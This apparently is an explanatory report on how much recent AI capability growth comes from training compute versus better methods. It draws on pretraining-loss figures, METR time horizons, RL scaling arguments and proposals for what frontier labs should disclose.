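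Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better methods raise algorithmic efficiency about 3.5-fold a year, with an interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. Combined with almost fivefold annual growth in training compute, effective compute would have grown about 17-fold a year. Methods would account for about 45% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

### Similar pretraining, longer horizons

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Commenters in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, note that this total includes RL and that the largest models may have used more, since the figure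 covers only most of the models.

The figure is an upper limit, so it doesn't show how fast compute grew. If one model took 10²⁵ operations and its successor took 9 × 10²⁵, both would be under the limit despite the ninefold increase. The figure does show that outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's compute, and any study that relied on those estimates would have attributed too much of the gain to scale.

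Pretraining loss is a better test because developers measure it before any RL. OpenAI published its figures in November 2026, and Kaplan compared them with AECI, Anthropic's counterpart to Epoch AI's index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. On METR's new tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon was about 5 minutes and o3's was about 2 hours, so the horizon grew more than twentyfold with hardly any improvement in pretraining. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had the lowest loss of the four models compared but scored 12 points below o3.

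OpenAI's pretraining loss also changed little over the longer period from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. But the artefact would have to be large to hide enough pretraining improvement to explain a twentyfold increase in time horizon.

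These comparisons rule out bigger or better pretraining as the main reason for o3's lead, but they don't rule out scale in general. OpenAI may have used far more compute for o3's RL, and o3 also generates many more thinking tokens. The comparisons also don't show that the base model was unimportant, since nobody has published results from applying the same RL to a weaker one.

Pretraining began to contribute more in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times as fast since February as it did from 2022 to 2025. More compute could explain this, but so could better data or a better architecture.

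Estimates of how much progress comes from better methods still vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts models and tests from different years on one scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If training compute grows almost fivefold a year, methods account for just over half of the progress. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests a share of 60% or 80%. These estimates are for general capability, so the shares for long tasks may differ.

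Whatever its share, algorithmic progress is much broader than targeted engineering. It includes better optimisers, which help a model with everything, as well as curricula designed to lengthen its horizon. Kaplan could be right that methods matter more than compute even if the engineering side is wrong that long tasks need their own methods. He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is close to Whitfill and colleagues' assumption about experiments.

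### A lasting change or a one-off rise

A change in the trend can be better evidence about causes than a steady trend, because fewer possible causes changed at the same time. Epoch AI found that its index of general capability began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Both changes came around the time companies turned to reasoning models and RL.

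Part of the acceleration in METR's time horizons may come from measuring task length in human time. Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, and the best models' horizons passed through that range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. But this can't explain the whole pattern, because Epoch AI's index also shows an acceleration and doesn't use human times.

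In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress in its general index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. It found no such evidence in a fourth measure, based on unusual machine learning problems. METR's measure and the mathematics index sped up together, which suggests that much of the gain on long tasks was part of a more general improvement. If companies had lengthened horizons mainly with special training for agents, METR's measure should have sped up more than the mathematics index. RL on mathematics and code could have produced the general improvement, as could longer reasoning. Scaffolds are a less likely cause, because METR gained little from elaborate ones.

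Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. Reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI cautions that companies also began using more compute to answer questions in the same few months, so we can't tell from the timing whether RL was the cause.

Some forecasters think the faster pace will be temporary. RL started as a tiny part of training, so companies could increase it very quickly without spending much. R1-Zero's RL used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. To match pretraining from that level, RL compute would have to grow about 27-fold relative to it, or roughly fivefold a year over two years. If pretraining compute itself grows 4.5-fold a year, RL compute would grow about 23-fold a year during that period. Once companies spend as much on RL as on pretraining, RL compute can't keep growing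 faster than their total budget for long.

If scores rise with the logarithm of RL compute, as Amodei claims, a slowdown in that compute's growth from 23-fold to 4.5-fold a year would halve the yearly gain from RL. The old trend would then resume from a higher level, perhaps less than a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. This argument concerns scale as much as method, because the temporary boost comes from rapidly increasing the compute used for one stage of training.

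The argument depends on RL methods staying about as efficient as they are. *ScaleRL*'s experiments suggest that a better recipe can raise the ceiling, and companies can keep designing longer tasks for models to practise on. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss also gives the trend a second source of growth, which may make a slowdown in the gains from RL hard to notice. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its measured horizon, but the intervals for the two models overlap too much for this to settle the matter.

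### What companies would have to publish

Separating the effects of compute and method takes at least four versions of a model, with the old and new methods each trained on the old amount of compute and on more. Suppose the old method gives a horizon of 1 hour with the old amount of compute and 2 hours with more, while the new method gives 3 hours and 10 hours. Compute alone doubles the horizon and the method alone triples it, so together they should give 6 hours if their effects were independent. The actual horizon is about 1.7 times that because the new method helps more at the larger scale, and this extra gain can't be credited to either compute or method alone.

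Such interactions may be common. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as ordinary ones in a small training run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Companies probably measure progress by estimating how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model. Davidson proposes that they also train a model with this year's methods and last year's compute, and publish both results.

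Outsiders have already run a small-scale experiment of this kind. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from the same years. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while changes to the model and training recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent.

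Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the limit that Kaplan mentions, and the tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions. They think careful data selection may matter less for large models. They also point out that changes to the model often made bigger runs possible, a benefit that their comparison at equal compute leaves out.

For time horizons, a company would need to test all four versions with the same scaffold and the same limit on thinking tokens. It would also need to report compute separately for pretraining, RL and experiments, and say how much of the RL used tasks chosen for their length. Without that last figure, nobody can distinguish general RL from training aimed at long tasks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies disclose how they allocate compute, which would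 provide part of this information.

Competition discourages developers from disclosing more. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence about how much AI speeds up its research. It then redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. A detailed account of which methods lengthen horizons, and by how much, would raise the same concern.
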